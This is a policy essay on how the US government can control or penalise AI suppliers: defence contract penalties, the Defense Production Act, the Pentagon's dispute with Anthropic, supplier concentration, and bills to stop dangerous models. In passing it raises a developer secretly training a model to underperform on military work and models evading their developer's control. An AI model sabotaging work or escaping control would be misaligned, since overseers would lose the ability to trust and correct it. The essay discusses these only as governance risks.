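A military that owns valuable machines may come to rely on the income from them. Indonesia has spent more than two decades dealing with an extreme case of this. From the 1950s, its army ran companies, cooperatives and charitable foundations to supplement its small official budget. These ventures gave officers money that parliament hadn't approved, and a personal interest in logging, property and other businesses that soldiers were in a good position to protect.

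In Indonesia, a clear law and a fixed deadline weren't enough to take business income away from officers who depended on it. In 2004, six years after the fall of the dictator Suharto, parliament banned soldiers from business and gave the government five years to take over every business the military owned, directly or indirectly. The armed forces listed about 1,500 business units. Officials then decided that most of the cooperatives and foundations existed for soldiers' welfare, so the military did not have to hand them over. As the deadline passed in October 2009, the president created a team to supervise them. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2010 that the military had kept most of its businesses, which at the last official count included stakes in 55 companies.

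The Pentagon gets nearly all its money from Congress, but its 2027 request includes $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund that could invest in AI hardware, among many other things. According to the Department of War's budget overview, the fund would need no appropriations after the first year, because sales of department assets and returns on its investments would finance it. An official who doesn't have to ask Congress for more money has much less reason to answer a committee's questions. The computing time the Army receives as rent is a smaller example, and a department with spare computing capacity of its own might want to sell that capacity too.

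Congress could avoid most of these problems by giving the machines to a civilian agency and funding them every year. The Energy Department is the obvious candidate, because its laboratories have decades of experience with supercomputers and contractors. The Pentagon would then be a customer, and the agency could keep logs of military use that the Pentagon couldn't delete. But the Energy Department also builds nuclear weapons, so it isn't a neutral outsider, and its secretary serves the same president as the defense secretary. A bipartisan commission would be more independent, if courts let it keep that independence.

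Soldiers would object that they can't wait for another agency's permission during a war. They made the same argument about nuclear weapons and gradually got their way. Truman began moving weapons to the military during the Korean War, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. A civilian owner of military AI would probably face that pressure sooner, because commanders already use AI models every day, while no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

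## Can a government penalise a supplier it depends on?

Without its own data centres, the Pentagon has to control its AI suppliers mainly by threatening to penalise them. Feaver's theory implies that such threats must be both costly and believable. American law offers several penalties, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Penalty | Legal test | Who decides | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
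| Ending a contract | The government's interest | A contracting officer | A board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Suspension | "Adequate evidence" of misconduct | An agency's debarring official | A federal district court |
| Debarment | Misconduct is more likely than not | The same official | A federal district court |
| Compulsory order under the Defense Production Act | "Necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | The president, or officials to whom he delegates the power | A federal district court |
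| Order to stop a model | No general test yet; the government has used export-control law | The Commerce Department | Courts, on narrow grounds |

### Losing the contract and losing everyone else's

A contracting officer can end an ordinary federal contract whenever that suits the government, even if the company has done nothing wrong. The government pays for finished work and the reasonable cost of stopping, but not the profit the company expected. To overturn the decision, the company has to prove something close to bad faith. If the company has failed to perform, the officer can also charge it the extra cost of a replacement. These rules don't automatically apply to an "other transaction" agreement, and it is less clear which court would hear a dispute over one.

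For a frontier developer, the loss would be tiny. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If OpenAI earned the whole $200 million ceiling of its 2025 agreement over two years, the Pentagon's share of its revenue would be:

$100 million ÷ $70 billion ≈ 0.14% a year

Even if the true revenue were half as large, the share would be under 0.3%. The later agreements for classified networks may be worth much more, but military sales would have to reach $3.5 billion a year to make up 5% of that revenue.

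Suspension and debarment are much stronger because they shut a company out of new contracts with every federal agency. A suspension takes effect at once and normally lasts up to a year while the government investigates. Debarment usually lasts up to three years, and the company can answer the charges first. Federal rules allow both only to protect the government and expressly forbid using them as punishment.

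Governments usually debar suppliers for fraud, other crimes or serious breaches of contract, so debarment is a poor fit for a developer that openly refuses a term before signing. It would fit better if a developer signed and then secretly trained its model to do military work badly.

Hegseth's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic did not require such misconduct, and it also threatened the company's sales to other firms. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) predicted that the designation would lose the company a lot of business and make investors doubt whether it was worth funding. Anthropic said it might lose several billion dollars in 2026. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times what it could have earned in a year from its own $200 million award, again assuming the award was spread over two years.

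However, that estimate included the ban on all commercial dealings with military contractors, which would be a strong penalty but was unlawful. The surviving designation is narrower and probably costs Anthropic far less. Investors seem to have agreed, because they bought the company's shares in November while the designation was still in force.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government force a company to supply it. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can make a company accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, he has delegated these powers, and the Commerce Department administers the priority system.

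The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further test, which requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that he can't otherwise meet defence needs without causing real hardship in the civilian market. The statute applies this test to controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so it might not protect a company that received a single order.

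Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the answer for a software company depends on what the government demands:

1. **The same model, but first.** The government could move to the front of the queue for Claude. Agencies already use this power regularly, including for software.
2. **The same model without the contract's limits.** The government would argue that it wants an existing product on new terms. Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of the service, and that it sells Claude without them to nobody. Commerce's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, but Commerce can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government.
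3. **A retrained model.** Making Anthropic train Claude to stop refusing certain tasks looks much more like ordering a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly allow. It would also raise an unsettled question about whether training a model is a form of speech.

The closest precedent for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, though the FBI relied on a weaker law. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. With so little precedent, nobody can be confident how a court would rule.

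The Act also has limits that matter for AI. It excludes contracts of employment, so an order would bind Anthropic but couldn't stop its engineers from resigning. The government can't use it to seize the model weights either, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts. The maximum penalty for wilful disobedience is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial, but an executive would take the prison term seriously. Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a judge for a restraining order within days.

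When Hegseth threatened Amodei with the Act on 24 February, officials said they could invoke it to keep using the software without Anthropic's agreement (Bloomberg Government, *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026). Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that Congress had not passed the Act to "extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea, and that it chose the designation instead.

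The two threats undermined each other. Anthropic pointed out in its complaint, quoted by Sherwood News, that the department called the company's models a danger to national security while planning to use them for another six months and suggesting it might commandeer them. A government can value a product and distrust its maker, but it makes little sense to force a supplier to keep providing software while saying the supplier might sabotage it.

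Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. But Amodei refused to comply two days later. The threat may still have influenced other developers, though several had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

The Act keeps expiring, which gives Congress an unusually good chance to narrow it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and during a lapse agencies can't sign new contracts with priority status, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Most of its powers were due to end again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its draft of a stopgap spending law, and Trump signed the law on 2 September. The law's authorities generally run to 11 December, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

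A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0. The president declares national emergencies himself, which weakens the limit.

### Boeing, SpaceX and Claude

In July 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new government contracts. Boeing employees had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while the two companies were competing to launch military satellites. The Air Force also moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, from Boeing to Lockheed. But it needed Boeing's rockets, so it granted waivers for particular launches during the suspension, which it lifted in March 2005.

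Boeing lost a significant amount of money, so the penalty still mattered even though the government's dependence weakened it. The longer-term result was worse for the government. Two months after the suspension ended, Boeing and Lockheed announced that they would merge their launch businesses. For most of the next decade, the Pentagon had only one supplier for its largest satellites and could not move the work elsewhere if that supplier misbehaved.

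After SpaceX ended that monopoly, it too became hard to punish. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they couldn't cancel most of them, because the Defense Department and NASA needed the work. SpaceX now owns xAI, which makes Grok, so if Grok failed seriously, the Pentagon would have to decide whether to exclude the company that launches many of its satellites.

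Claude was much easier to replace than a rocket, although one senior official had told Axios that cutting ties would be "an enormous pain in the ass", as quoted by Reason. The six-month phase-out should have ended in late August. On 10 September about a tenth of the classified work still had to move, and the department hoped to finish by the end of the month. Michael told Vincent that the work on Maven, the military's main AI system for targeting and intelligence, had moved "months ago".

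Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. But he wrote the case for excluding Anthropic, so he has a reason to describe the change favourably. The department has published neither the cost of the change nor a comparison of the models' accuracy. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home, but blamed the models less than the features GenAI.mil lacks, such as agents and access to email. The National Security Agency's reported use of Anthropic's newest model is better evidence of a gap in quality, because an agency would be unlikely to risk using an excluded supplier if the substitutes were just as good.

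Michael also called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company made it. The department can now penalise a model developer without losing its only supplier. That also makes it easier to penalise one unfairly, since Anthropic's position as the only classified supplier had given the company some protection against an angry official. A government with many suppliers therefore needs better courts and clearer rules than one too dependent on its suppliers to punish them.

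### Do eight suppliers solve the problem?

Only three of the eight suppliers on the Pentagon's May list are top model developers, and one of them, OpenAI, rents computers from two other suppliers on the list, Microsoft and Oracle. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, from 2022, is with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. If the department excluded Microsoft for misconduct, it might also lose some of the machines that run OpenAI's models.

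Suppose each of three model developers has a 5% chance of no longer serving the department in any given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If all three run their models in one cloud company's data centres, and that company has the same 5% chance of stopping, the department has at least a one in 20 chance of losing all three.

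The real risk is probably between these figures. Google runs its models on its own machines, and classified systems use separate facilities from public ones. But the public can't tell which classified models share a building, a power supply or an owner. The department could ask its suppliers, and could require at least two of its models to run on different companies' machines. It could also keep a model with published weights on its own computers as another fallback.

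### Who can order a model to stop?

The strongest measure the government has used against a developer was a Commerce Department restriction on who could use its models, not a contract penalty or an order under the Defense Production Act. On 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic shut both off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It had released them three days earlier, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

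Officials cited national security and didn't call the order a penalty, but it deprived Anthropic of its best products for nearly three weeks, which cancelling a contract could not have done. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export-control law, which normally governs transfers of technology, not the use of a model. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so to challenge the order in court, Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

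Two proposals would create a specific power to stop a model. Anthropic has pitched a draft bill to legislators, which Politico first reported in October. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A nuclear operating licence puts the burden of proof on the other side:

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Nuclear operating licence |
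|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | Commerce must show a judge that the risk is imminent | Commerce must have "adequate evidence" of an imminent risk | The operator must give reasonable assurance of safety |
| Size of the harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same | No fixed number |
| Who can stop it | A federal judge in Washington | The Commerce Secretary | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
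| When a court is involved | Before the stop | After a final order | After the commission decides |

Both proposals set the same threshold for harm but cover different causes. Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes such as theft or extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

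Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act differ most over the role of judges. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that, under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and Commerce couldn't act without a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could immediately issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days if the danger left no time to hear the company. The company could demand a hearing, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, and during those 45 days courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable, and a court could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

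The June restrictions lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a stop of that length could begin and end without any judge asking whether the evidence was good enough. Anthropic's draft would prevent this, which is obviously in Anthropic's interest. But a judge would need time to understand technical evidence that mostly comes from the developer, while a model that has escaped its controls may do great damage within a day. Congress could add judicial review with almost no loss of speed by letting the Secretary act first and making the order lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a week.

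Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an order could owe $10 million in fines for each day of a violation. OpenAI takes in about $70 billion a year, or $190 million a day, so the fine would be only around 5% of its revenue. The bill's prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations would probably deter executives more.

Both proposals would also forbid other officials from stopping a model by other means. The FRONTIER Act includes the president in this ban, but only when the reason is an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that wanted to repeat the June order could cite another national security reason. The wording of Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, seems broader. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

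Neither bill would do much to restrain the armed forces. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and the official who could stop a model would serve the same president as the defense secretary. The Pentagon would presumably defend a model it relied on, as it defended xAI's data centre. The bill lets that official stop a model for some users and not others, so the public could lose access while soldiers kept using it, much as the Air Force kept launching Boeing's rockets.

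A stop order also works only if the developer can shut down its model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. Developers could then shut down models on their own servers, but not copies that others run from published or stolen weights.

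None of these bills had passed by early December. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, whereas Anthropic's draft would replace some state rules, including California's, however strong they are.

A licence like those for nuclear plants would give the government a stronger position than any of them. An operator can't start a reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is satisfied that it is safe, and the commission can withdraw its approval without proving that an accident is near. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained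 staff. Under a rule like the one in the FRONTIER Act, the commission would have had to show that the sleeping operators created an imminent risk of mass casualties, which would have been difficult.

Licensing would be harder to apply to AI than to nuclear reactors because engineers know much more about how reactors fail than about how AI models do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but an AI developer may release several models in a year. Tests before release are also unreliable, so if developers had to prove that their models were safe, they might release very few advanced ones. If the government instead had to prove that a model was dangerous, it would seldom be able to stop the release in time.
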